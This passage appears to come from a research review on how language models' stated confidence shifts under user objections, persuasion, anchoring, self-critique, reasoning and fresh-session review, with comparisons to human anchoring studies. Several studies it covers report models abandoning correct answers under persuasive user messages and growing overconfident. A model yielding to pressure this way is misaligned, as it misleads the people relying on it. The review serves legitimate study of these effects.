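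Bui also tried the list with no user involved, which makes it a form of self-critique. On 500 exam questions, each model drafted an answer, listed the claims that answer depended on, rechecked the least certain one, and multiplied its confidence levels to get a final figure. Brier scores improved in all four models, from 0.704 to 0.472 in the weakest and from 0.438 to 0.344 in the strongest.

Much of this improvement may come from multiplying the confidence levels of the separate claims. Three claims at 80%, 75% and 80% give a final confidence of 48%, whatever the recheck finds, and lower numbers improve the score when a model is this overconfident. Even after the improvement, all four models had worse scores than the 0.12 to 0.25 they would have got by stating their overall accuracy every time.

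### Persuasion over several turns

A user who keeps arguing can harm calibration more. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama-3.1-8B factual questions and then sent messages that used various tactics to persuade it to change its answers. After one message, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.064 to 0.264 on TriviaQA, and by 0.14 and 0.10 on two other question sets. The model changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

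These figures use the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. When it stated its confidence in words instead, the ECE on TriviaQA was worse, at 0.220 before the message and 0.417 after. Two other small models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, also became less calibrated.

The challenge worsened calibration by making the model more overconfident, because the model could switch answers. In Bui's code review, the claim stayed the same and confidence in it fell. Here, a model could abandon a right answer and be just as sure of the wrong one that replaced it. Among the conversations in which confidence rose, 24% on average had gone from a right answer to a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues kept the ECE below 0.10 at every turn by training a small separate network on answers already marked right or wrong to estimate confidence from the model's internal state.

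In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) sent six models up to four messages arguing for a wrong answer. The yes-or-no questions covered general knowledge, medicine and hate speech. After each message, the researchers checked the model's answer with a separate question, which they left out of the conversation so that it couldn't affect later turns. On average, GPT-4o-mini avoided being misled in 72% of cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 3.5%. Larger models weren't always more resistant, since the rate was 49% for Qwen2.5-7B but 32.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, which is ten times larger.

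In some runs, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5. For answers that eventually changed, average confidence started at 4.2 and fell with each message until the change. A drop in confidence could therefore serve as an early warning that an answer might change.

Asking models for their confidence also made them easier to mislead in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. The request may have exposed doubts that would otherwise have had no effect, or the extra task may have interfered with the answer. Either way, asking for confidence during a challenge may change the result of an experiment.

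In a related test, a system prompt telling GPT-4o-mini to maintain correct answers despite persuasive arguments raised its resistance from 60% to 95%. But all the messages in these experiments were misleading, so a model that had become less likely to change any answer, right or wrong, would have scored just as well. Huang and colleagues would have needed to include some valid corrections to test whether the prompt made the model resist those too.

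### Why outside challenges move confidence more than self-critique

Qwen's ECE never changed by more than about 0.04 in the self-critique experiments, whereas one round of persuasion raised Llama's by 0.10 to 0.20. This comparison is rough because no study has given the same models both treatments on the same questions. But the difference is large, and it has at least two plausible explanations.

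One possible explanation is that models respond to who is speaking. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues lowered confidence in an answer just by moving it to the user's turn. Training that rewards agreement with users would similarly make models less confident after a complaint. In a debate, by contrast, the model's task is to defeat the objection, so its confidence rises. If the quality of the arguments were the main influence, a complaint with no argument shouldn't lower confidence, and two copies of a model debating each other shouldn't both grow surer of winning.

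The other reason models respond more strongly to a user's objection than to a self-critique is that the user may have noticed a real problem, such as the program crashing. Like a sincere dissenter, the user chooses to object, whereas a model writes a self-critique whenever someone asks for one. Responding somewhat more strongly to the user is therefore justified, although models may also give opposing advice more weight than it deserves.

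The movement is often indiscriminate because a vague complaint applies equally well to right and wrong work. To respond selectively, the model has to find the mistake itself, which it also fails to do in self-critique. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer is specific but misleading, and a model without independent evidence may not be able to tell it from a good correction. Concrete hints worked better in Bui's exam questions because they gave the model something to test. The rule for vague complaints requires asking the user which case failed, which is a way to get such a hint.

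## Experiments on anchoring, by numbers and by earlier answers

Anchoring is a natural explanation when an objection barely changes someone's confidence, because the person had already settled on a number. In most anchoring experiments, the experimenter supplies the number. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe the best-known one, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974), in *Anchoring effect*. People saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number. They then estimated the percentage. The average estimate was 25% after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% after it stopped at 65.

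Offering a prize for the best estimate does not remove the anchoring effect, and neither does warning people, even when they are told which way the number will bias them. Experience also gives little protection. In one study, trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience considered a demand for a prison sentence of either 12 or 34 months. Their sentences were almost 8 months longer after the higher one, although they knew that a computer science student had made the demand.

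If a random number can anchor a person's estimate, their own first answer might anchor it more strongly, since they presumably had a reason for giving it.

### Two accounts of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. In their account, people start from the anchor, move in the direction they think is right, and stop too soon, perhaps at the first value that seems plausible. For example, someone estimating the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, because water freezes there, and work downwards until a temperature sounds reasonable, which leaves them at the upper edge of the plausible range.

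This means that an objection should lower an overconfident person's confidence, but not by enough. Suppose someone is 90% sure, hears an objection, and now considers any figure from 60% to 80% reasonable. They move down from 90% and stop at 80%. Further objections will lower their confidence only if they make 80% seem unreasonable too.

Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed a different explanation, selective accessibility. To compare something with an anchor, people test whether the anchor could be the true value, so they recall facts that fit it. Someone who considers whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks may think of expensive makes such as Mercedes and BMW. Those makes are still in mind when the person estimates the price, so the estimate ends up too close to the anchor. This resembles Koriat and colleagues' account of overconfidence, in which people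 search their memory mainly for reasons that favour their answer.

If selective accessibility is right, an objection helps by bringing neglected facts to mind. A general warning would then fail because it supplies none of them. Extra reasons in favour of the anchor should also have little effect, since people have already thought of most of those reasons.

Anchors can also work as hints, because a person may assume that whoever mentioned a number had a reason for choosing it. Mussweiler and colleagues reject this as a general explanation because random numbers also work as anchors, but it remains plausible when the number comes from a customer or a colleague.

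### Arguing against an anchor

*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested whether considering the opposite reduces anchoring. In the first of two studies, an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 car mechanics and dealers and asked what it was worth. The experimenter suggested either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks, and the expert said whether that was too low or too high. Half of the experts then gave their own estimate. The others first heard that a friend of the experimenter disagreed with the suggested price, and had to give reasons why that price might be wrong before making their estimate. The table shows average estimates in marks.

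| What the experts did | After 5,000 | After 2,800 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated straight away | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 |
| Argued against the suggested price first | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 |

Arguing against the anchor reduced the gap by 696 marks, or two thirds. The reduction is statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise because each of the four groups had only 15 experts. The published test statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 1,370 marks.

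The result is harder to interpret because experts who heard that the friend considered 5,000 marks too high received a second opinion as well as a request for arguments, and either could have lowered their estimates. Mussweiler and colleagues credit the arguments, partly because experts who listed more of them against the high price gave lower estimates, but that correlation (−0.39) was not statistically significant. For the low price, more arguments against it should have gone with higher estimates, but the correlation was −0.23. The researchers suggest that the low price seemed reasonable to the experts, who found an average of only 1.3 arguments against it, compared with 2.7 against the high one.

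A smaller gap also doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate. An independent expert thought that a dealer would buy the car for 3,300 marks and sell it for 4,500. Both groups' average estimates moved closer to 3,300 after they argued against the anchor. But if the experts were estimating the selling price, the high-anchor group's average moved further from the correct figure of about 4,500.

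The second study is closer to calibration because its anchors were probabilities. Thirty-one students estimated the chance that Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated as a candidate. They first considered a figure of 80% for one event and 20% for the other, having read in the instructions that the figures were random. Before estimating, one group listed three arguments that each event would happen, another listed three that it wouldn't, and a third listed none. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations above or below the average for the question.

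| Arguments listed | After 80% | After 20% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | −0.39 | 0.76 |
| The event will happen | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| The event won't happen | −0.26 | −0.67 | 0.41 |

Estimates moved in the direction the arguments supported, and the size of the gap did not differ significantly between the groups. Arguing against the anchor therefore seems to have added a separate influence in the opposite direction without weakening the anchor's own effect.

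Arguing against the anchor shifted estimates more than the anchor did. Without arguments, estimates were 0.76 higher after an 80% anchor than after a 20% one. Among people who had argued against their anchor, they were 0.38 *lower* after 80% (−0.26 compared with 0.12). With about ten students in each group, the exact amount of overcorrection is uncertain. But if the two effects are separate, they need not be the same size, so an objection could correct too little or too much. Mussweiler and colleagues note that considering the opposite can distort an initially accurate judgement.

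The study only weakly supports selective accessibility. Arguments against the anchor moved estimates by 0.63 and 0.51, and arguments in its favour moved them by 0.52 and 0.28. The difference was in the direction the account predicts but was not significant, so people apparently had not already thought of all the supporting arguments.

### Failed tests of both accounts

The best direct evidence for selective accessibility came from reaction times. After comparing the price of German cars with a high anchor, people recognized words such as "Mercedes" faster, and after a low anchor they recognized "VW" faster. Harris and colleagues (2019) found no signs of selective accessibility in five experiments, four of which used a test from the earlier literature, although anchoring itself was robust. FORRT, an open-science group, lists this in its replication database as a failed replication of Mussweiler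 and Strack's 2000 study, *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*.

Other results on selective accessibility are mixed. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, reported that anchors have less effect when the question already brings the same information to mind, as selective accessibility predicts. In a later study, *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, Bahník had people name an example of the thing they had just compared with an anchor, such as a particular car. The study reported that the anchor did not bring to mind examples associated with its value.

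The idea that anchoring comes from insufficient adjustment has also failed a test. If people adjust step by step from the anchor, those in a hurry should stop closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no such effect in four preregistered studies with 898 people. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a figure that was half or double the true length. A two-minute limit cut the median time from 266 seconds to 124. Estimates were longer after high anchors than after low ones, by 1,629 km with the limit and about 1,507 km without it. These two anchoring effects did not differ significantly.

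These studies are not decisive. People with the time limit worked faster but did not report feeling more hurried. In two of the four studies, anchoring was weak or absent, so those two could hardly show whether time pressure increases it. Röseler and colleagues recommend discarding the current version of the insufficient adjustment explanation, though they still think some adjustment model is the most promising approach. They regard selective accessibility as already falsified.

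Anchoring is therefore much better established than either explanation of it. So it is unclear whether objections work by reminding people of facts they had neglected or only by suggesting a different number.

### Numbers as anchors for language models

In tests from 2024, Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun found that step-by-step reasoning, reflection, and an instruction to ignore the anchor were not enough to stop language models from following misleading hints. Giving a model hints from several angles worked better, perhaps because no single hint could dominate.

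Models now reason at length before they answer, which ought to help if anchoring comes from hasty judgement. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 12,350 calls to seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. The models made 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases, by choosing an option on a numbered scale. Each decision had a version with the biasing element, such as an irrelevant number, and a version without it. The bias score is

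(average option with the biasing element − average option without it) / (number of options − 1)

with the sign set so that positive scores mean a shift in the direction typical of people. The average for anchoring was 0.163. On an 11-point scale, this means that an irrelevant number moved the answer by 1.6 options. Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that clearly ran in the human direction, and it did so in all seven models.

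Reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. Across all six biases, bias scores, ignoring their direction, were 0.031 larger for models that reasoned than for matched models that didn't (p = 0.157). Bias also did not fall as models used more reasoning tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process). But the range of reasoning was narrow. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620 tokens, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever limit Kraishan requested. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model averaged more than 1,000 at every setting, and their reasoning couldn't be turned off. Newer models may reason for far longer, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of long deliberation on bias.

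Kraishan also tested an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five decisions, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the original effect, and this was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Kraishan contrasts this with the lack of any gain from reasoning. But the comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models had a standard error of about 0.021, so a change of 0.015 could easily have gone undetected.

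It is unclear why restating the anchor would help, since repeating a number gives no reason against it and should, if anything, keep it in mind. But the instruction covered every number in the prompt, so it may have drawn the model's attention to the relevant ones. An instruction to argue against the anchor would have tested objections better.

### The first answer as an anchor

In experiments with numerical anchors, researchers can choose the anchor at random. It is harder to test whether someone's own first answer acts as an anchor, because people can't forget that answer on request. Researchers can run this test on a language model by recording its answer and confidence, deleting the answer from the conversation, and asking again.

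Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, did this with 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two options. Their main model was Google's Gemma 3 12B. After its first answer, the model received a second prompt that either showed the answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also reported advice from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its own answer blanked out. (There was no real adviser, and the researchers set the advice in advance.)

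They measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the two options, after a statistical correction for overconfidence. They then compared its final confidence in the option it had first chosen with that of an ideal reasoner who started from the same initial confidence and trusted the stated accuracy. For example, if the model is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, confidence should fall to

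(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The table shows the average gap between the model and the ideal reasoner. Positive numbers mean overconfidence and negative ones underconfidence.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | 0.086 |

When the model received no advice and couldn't see its earlier answer, its confidence matched the ideal almost exactly, so being asked twice did no harm by itself. Showing the model that answer, still without advice, raised overconfidence to 21 points, although the answer gave it no new information. The model never changed its answer in that condition. Across all conditions, it changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the earlier one and 32.5% when it couldn't.

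When advice opposed the model's first answer and that answer was hidden, the model's confidence in it fell 2.6 times as far as it should have, and the model switched to the other option 85% of the time. When the first answer was shown, the model switched 39% of the time.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to opposing advice but not to supportive advice, which moved confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have. Part of that contrast could come from the percentage scale, because a confident model has little room to become more confident. Suppose a model is 85% sure, its adviser is right 70% of the time, and it treats all advice as twice as strong as it is (it squares the likelihood ratio). Its confidence would move 1.5 times as far as it should after agreement and 2.4 times as far after disagreement. The measured contrast is larger, so the scale probably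 doesn't explain all of it.

### How two errors can pass for calibration

The other figures in the table show that the bottom right one, 0.086, looks fairly small only because two large errors partly offset each other. Seeing its own answer made the model too confident, and opposing advice made it not confident enough. A researcher who tested the model only in the usual way, with its first answer in view, might miss this and conclude that it responds to disagreement almost as it should.

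The model that is 80% sure should fall to 63% when the adviser disagrees. If its errors matched the averages in the table, it would fall to 33% with its answer hidden and to 72% with its answer shown. The 72% is much closer to 63%, but not because the model weighed the advice well.

When the adviser disagreed and the answer was shown, the model was slightly overconfident. Adding the two errors would instead give a gap of 0.210 − 0.300, or −0.09, which is slight underconfidence. The sum is too low because showing the answer raised confidence by 39 points when the adviser disagreed, but by only 21 when there was no advice. One likely reason is that confidence had more room to rise after the advice had lowered it.

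Calibration of this kind is fragile, because a change in the set-up can remove one error and leave the other. For instance, if a developer passed a question and a critic's opinion to a new session without the original answer, the model would no longer favor its earlier answer, but nothing would offset its overreaction to criticism. A persuasive user might also tip the balance toward overreaction, and a very weak objection might leave the overconfidence almost unchanged.

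Overconfidence on some questions can also cancel underconfidence on others within a single condition. When the model's answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, the model's tendency to switch changed abruptly with its initial confidence. With an adviser who was right half the time, which is no better than chance on a two-option question, the model usually switched if its initial confidence was below 77% and usually kept its answer if it was above.

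The comparison with an ideal reasoner also differs from ordinary calibration. The adviser disagreed in certain runs whether or not the first answer was right, so the advice carried no real information about the city. The scores measure how well the model used the accuracy it was told to assume, not how often its final answers were right at each level of confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues found the same tendency to keep a visible answer in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview. A statistical model they fitted to four-option factual questions also predicted Gemma's confidence on school maths problems, so the pattern isn't specific to geography. All three language models are older, and the size of each error may differ in current ones.

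### Whose answer it is

A random number can anchor people even though nobody endorses it as an answer. If a model's first answer were an anchor of this kind, it should influence the model equally whoever gave it. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by telling Gemma that the answer on display came from another model of similar size. The effect of displaying the answer disappeared, with Gemma changing from its original answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden.

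They conclude that the model's behavior reflects a tendency toward self-consistency, not merely anchoring to any earlier response. To check whether the model was just copying the visible text, they gave it a simple task, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its right answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when it had been replaced, compared with 8.8% when it was the model's own. Its answers therefore still depended on the question, though it kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time on a task it could do perfectly.

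Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar effect of ownership on stated confidence. The model gave the same answer 16 to 27 points more confidence when it appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation than when it appeared in the user's. An anchor that worked regardless of its source couldn't explain that difference. The researchers put each of the four options in the model's turn, one after another, so the model hadn't necessarily chosen the answer it was rating. The effect therefore depends on the answer being labelled as the model's own, even if the model didn't reason its way to it.

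The options were mutually exclusive, so confidence in the four should have added up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the total averaged 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. The effect of presenting the answers as the user's varied widely between models. When models stated a percentage, the difference was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and under 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. In OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.2, it was 8 to 22 points, depending on the method.

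It is less clear whether changing the label helped the models tell right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw no clear difference in how confidence changed for right and wrong answers, except in one group of wrong answers. The models' confidence in these was close to 0% when the answers came from the user and up to 60% when they appeared as the models' own.

In people, changing the apparent source of an argument does seem to improve discrimination. Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Hugo Mercier (2016) had people solve reasoning problems and write an argument for each answer. Participants then judged arguments about the same problems that were presented as other people's. One was their own, which the researchers disguised by misreporting the answer the participant had given.

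Many participants did not notice that the argument they were shown as someone else's was their own. In two experiments, 56% and 58% of these participants rejected the argument, which they had written a few minutes before. They were also more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong. The participants could therefore find faults in their own reasoning, but looked for them properly only when they thought the reasoning was someone else's. The experiments didn't measure confidence, but they did show that participants could reject bad arguments more often than good ones, as a useful critic must.

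Ownership may also help explain why the reasons people wrote against their own answers in the 1980 experiments had so little effect on their confidence, since they knew they were criticizing their own position. Disguising a person's argument as someone else's is hardly practical, but one line of code can move a model's answer into the user's turn.

### Review in a fresh session

Another way to separate a model from its answer is to have it review the work in a new session. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, technical documents and scripts for talks, each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed the work under four conditions, which differed in how much of the original conversation it could see.

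The table shows averages for each piece of work. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors that the reviewer found with the share of reported problems that matched a planted error.

| What the reviewer saw | Problems reported | Planted errors found (of 5) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, the work only | 4.5 | 1.4 | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 5.6 | 1.4 | 27.1% |
| New session, the work and the original request | 4.3 | 1.1 | 23.8% |
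| Same session, a second review | 5.5 | 1.1 | 21.7% |

Reviewing the work in a new session was significantly better than reviewing it a second time in the same session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review in the original session (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper had reported an advantage over all three alternatives. Song excluded one run after discovering that its records could not be verified, and withdrew that conclusion.

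A single review found 1.4 errors on average, both in the original session and in a new one. If the original conversation were a strong anchor, the review in that session should have found clearly fewer. The second reviewer could see the first review's list of problems, and may have done poorly because it reported weaker ones to have something new to say. Reviewers also wrote in Korean in the original session but in English in new ones, and the program that matched their reports to the planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords.

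Song cites more direct evidence from Ken Tsui (2026), who gave 14 open-source models identical errors, presented either as their own output or as outside text. The models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they corrected in outside text, with an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5%. None of the 14 was trained in extended reasoning, so newer models may do better.

Most of the problems that reviewers reported in Song's experiment, even in new sessions, did not match a planted error. Some may have been real mistakes that nobody had planted. If not, the reviewers often objected to sound work, and lowering confidence after every objection would have lowered it for a good deal of that work. Song counted errors and did not ask for confidence, so the experiment can't show whether a new session improves calibration.

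### What anchoring can and cannot explain

A simple formula makes it easier to see which failures anchoring could produce. Let c be the confidence someone states before an objection, and u the confidence they would have reached after it if they had never stated c. If the anchor has a weight w between 0 and 1, their final confidence is

wc + (1 − w)u

In the earlier example, 100 answers all start at 90% confidence, and 70 are right. A critic flags 30 of the 100. Without anchoring, confidence would fall to 33% for the flagged answers and 86% for the rest, which is perfectly calibrated. With w = 0.5, it falls only to 62% and 88%. The ECE is then 0.10, so anchoring has blocked half of the improvement. But the AUROC is 0.76, the same as without anchoring, because the flagged answers still have lower confidence than the others.

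Anchoring can therefore explain why confidence moves in the right direction but stays too close to its starting value. It is less convincing as the reason why a critique fails to improve discrimination. If all the answers start at similar confidence, even a small response to informative objections should separate the doubtful ones. When it doesn't, the objections were probably uninformative, or the person or model ignored them altogether. (If the starting values differ widely, a strong anchor could also preserve their original order and so hide an informative critique.)

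The formula always gives a result between c and u. If an objection is a reason to be less sure, anchoring can shrink the fall in confidence but can't turn it into a rise. So it doesn't explain why models become more confident of winning as a debate goes on, or why students who struggled to list ten alternatives found the actual outcome more inevitable. It also can't explain overreaction, such as when Gemma switched answers 85% of the time after an adviser disagreed and its own answer was hidden.

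An anchor affects only how far confidence falls, so anchoring also does not explain why confidence can fall equally for right and wrong answers, as it did when users complained about code without naming a fault.

Confidence may stay exactly the same after objections because the objections were uninformative, so unchanged confidence doesn't prove anchoring. To show that the starting point is responsible, an experimenter has to change it while keeping the evidence the same, by assigning different anchors or hiding the first answer. Most experiments on objections do neither. Zong and colleagues, for example, let the model see all its earlier responses during every round of self-critique, so their results can't show how much of self-critique's failure came from seeing those responses and how much from the model having nothing new to say about them.

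## Records of model reasoning and internal measurements of confidence

Models trained to reason often recheck their answers without being asked. Because they write out their reasoning, researchers can find where an answer first appears and see whether later checking changes it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) did this with 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, across five sets of maths problems.

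Another language model read each solution line by line and marked every line that reached a candidate answer. People who reviewed 426 of these marks judged 94% of them correct. The text between one candidate answer and the next counted as a reflection. A reflection was confirming if it repeated a right answer or the same wrong one, and correcting if it changed a wrong answer to a right one.

Over 90% of reflections confirmed the model's existing answer, and in most cases under 2% corrected it. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

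The 2% figure makes reflection look weaker than it is, because most reflections follow answers that are already right. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions with three reflections each, its first answer is right in 70 of them, and it corrects 3 of the 30 wrong ones. Only 3 of its 300 reflections, or 1%, corrected an answer, even though the model fixed 10% of its mistakes.

In the same example, an answer that survives checking is right 70 times out of 97, so confidence in it should rise only from 70% to 72%. A model that treats repeated confirmation as strong evidence will become overconfident. Kang and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence, so their results don't show whether this happens. They also counted only what came after the first candidate answer, which leaves out any doubts expressed earlier in the reasoning.

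Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether models need reflections that only affirm earlier steps. These reflections often begin with "Wait", and models tend to give that opening word a lower probability than in other reflections. Blocking the word whenever its probability was low shortened the output of five models by 8% to 19%, with almost no change in accuracy. The method also blocks some useful reflections and misses affirming ones that begin with other words.

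Maths problems have one right answer, which makes mistakes easier to recognize. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models a more open task in *Illusions of reflection*. The models had to write trick questions for a psychological test without copying existing ones. Only 59 of the first 256 questions met the rules. For each failure, the model explained what had gone wrong, wrote advice for itself and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, so the second attempts repaired about 27% of the failures.

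When a second attempt also failed, it failed in the same way as the first attempt 85% of the time (81% when counted by original failures). Some repetition is likely by chance if one kind of failure, such as copying, is much more common than the others. But the advice made little difference, as the rate was 89% when models simply tried again and 84% to 85% when they used their own advice. This task was easier than ordinary self-critique in one respect, because the researchers told the models which questions had failed. Three language models did the marking, and they agreed only moderately with human markers.

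### Considering alternatives and reasoning for longer

Reflection can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a model answered "Cleisthenes" to a history question wherever they cut off its reasoning. Its confidence fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him. Kang and colleagues' method would count all of this reflection as confirmation because the answer stayed the same.

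Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base models, using six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Better answers don't explain this. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, for example, GLM-Z1 was right 82% of the time and its ordinary counterpart 81%, but GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029 against 0.084 and an AUROC of 0.777 against 0.675. (The published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical to three decimal places throughout. One set is probably a copying error, which would affect six of the 36 comparisons.)

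The researchers removed one part of the reasoning at a time and had the model answer again from what was left, to find out which parts mattered. The table shows the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on TriviaQA.

| Reasoning the model could see | Share right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
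| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives from the model's reasoning made its calibration about as poor as with no reasoning. It also lowered the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so considering alternatives had done more than lower confidence in every answer. Removing phrases such as "maybe" made the model overconfident but improved its AUROC, which suggests that the phrases had lowered confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

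The model's assessment of its own confidence mattered much less than the alternatives. This is consistent with the finding that asking models for several answers works better than asking them to criticize one. But removing the alternatives also leaves text that supports only one answer, so the model may have become overconfident because it was reading a one-sided case.

Other studies have found that more reasoning worsens calibration. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and a Gemini model on five benchmarks. The models often gave wrong answers more than 85% confidence, and they became more overconfident as the amount of reasoning increased from low to medium to high, especially on the questions they got wrong.

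Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report the same trend in Gemini 2.5 Flash on a different task. The model guessed whether climate scientists had rated their confidence in a published statement as low, medium, high or very high, and with longer reasoning its guesses became too high. This error is about the scientists' opinions, so it doesn't show how well the model judges its own answers. Web search raised the accuracy of the related Gemini 2.5 Pro from 49% to 89%, which Lacombe and colleagues take as a sign that models need information more than reasoning. But the original reports print the ratings beside the statements, so the search may have found the ratings themselves.

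A third study is too inconsistent to add much. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that calibration first improves with more reasoning and then worsens. Yet in their test of a small Llama model on 47 trick questions, the ECE fell from 0.104 to 0.050 to 0.015 as they allowed more reasoning. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every reasoning level, which is impossible with an ECE that low.

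The favourable and unfavourable results differ mainly in the amounts of reasoning compared. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning with little or no reasoning, while Mei and colleagues compared a lot of reasoning with less. Both results could be right if the first alternatives a model considers are informative and further reasoning mostly confirms its answer. Yoon and colleagues found some support for this explanation. When they added "Wait" to the end of models' reasoning to make them continue, calibration did not reliably improve further. The questions also differed, with Yoon and colleagues' clearest evidence coming from trivia, whereas Mei and colleagues found the worst calibration on questions that require expertise.

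Mei and colleagues also had models review finished reasoning and give a new confidence in the original answer, which they could not change. The models received a neutral prompt, an instruction to look for flaws, or that same instruction with the earlier confidence hidden. As with other self-critique prompts, the effect on calibration depended on the model. More critical review improved calibration in o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

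### Predicting a belief from the one before it

If reasoning mostly confirms what a model already believes, its starting belief should predict how that belief will change. He and colleagues found this entrenchment in almost all their tests of step-by-step reasoning, including those of DeepSeek R1, the only model they tested that was trained to reason. For R1, the slope relating the change in belief to the starting belief was positive in all nine combinations of question type and prompt, ranging from 0.012 to 0.069 per step. One model is not enough to show how reasoning training affects entrenchment, and He and colleagues leave that question to later work.

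Errors by the judge model that scored these beliefs bias the slope. If the judge happens to score the starting belief too high, the next score will probably be lower even if the belief hasn't changed. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* points out that this can make an ideal reasoner appear to overreact. If the errors in successive scores are independent, an ideal reasoner's measured slope is

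−v / (s + v)

where s is the variance of the true beliefs and v the variance of the errors. With standard deviations of 0.20 for the beliefs and 0.05 for the errors, the slope is −0.06 instead of zero. The models in the biochemical experiments still overreacted to new data after a correction for this bias. For He and colleagues, the bias runs the other way. Random scoring errors would have hidden entrenchment, so they can't explain the positive slopes, and the true slopes may be larger.

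All of these studies rely on written reasoning, which may not show what determined the answer. Weatherhead and colleagues cite earlier work in which models answered correctly but gave explanations that left out or contradicted the basis for the answer. In the biochemical experiments, 92% of the reasoning mentioned exploring new options, but how strongly a model expressed that intention did not correlate with how unusual its choices were. The researchers attribute this to a lack of competence, not insincerity.

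### Confidence stored beside the answer

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's written reasoning by changing its internal activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Dharshan Kumaran, who led the experiments on hidden first answers, used this approach with Conmy and other colleagues in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) to investigate when a model forms the confidence it later reports. The model might work out its confidence when someone asks for it, or it might assess its answer automatically and retrieve that assessment later.

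The experiments rely on the fact that a model's activations at one token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In the prompts, a line break separated the answer from the request for a confidence rating, so activations at the line break could depend on the question and the answer but not on the request. If those activations determine the rating, the model must have assessed the answer before it processed the request. The table shows the main interventions at the line break in Gemma 3 27B.

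| Intervention | What the researchers did at the line break | Effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Added the typical difference between high- and low-confidence cases, or subtracted it | Rose or fell accordingly |
| Patching | Scrambled the answer, which destroyed confidence, then restored the original activations here only | Partly recovered |
| Noising | Replaced the activations with an average | Partly disrupted |
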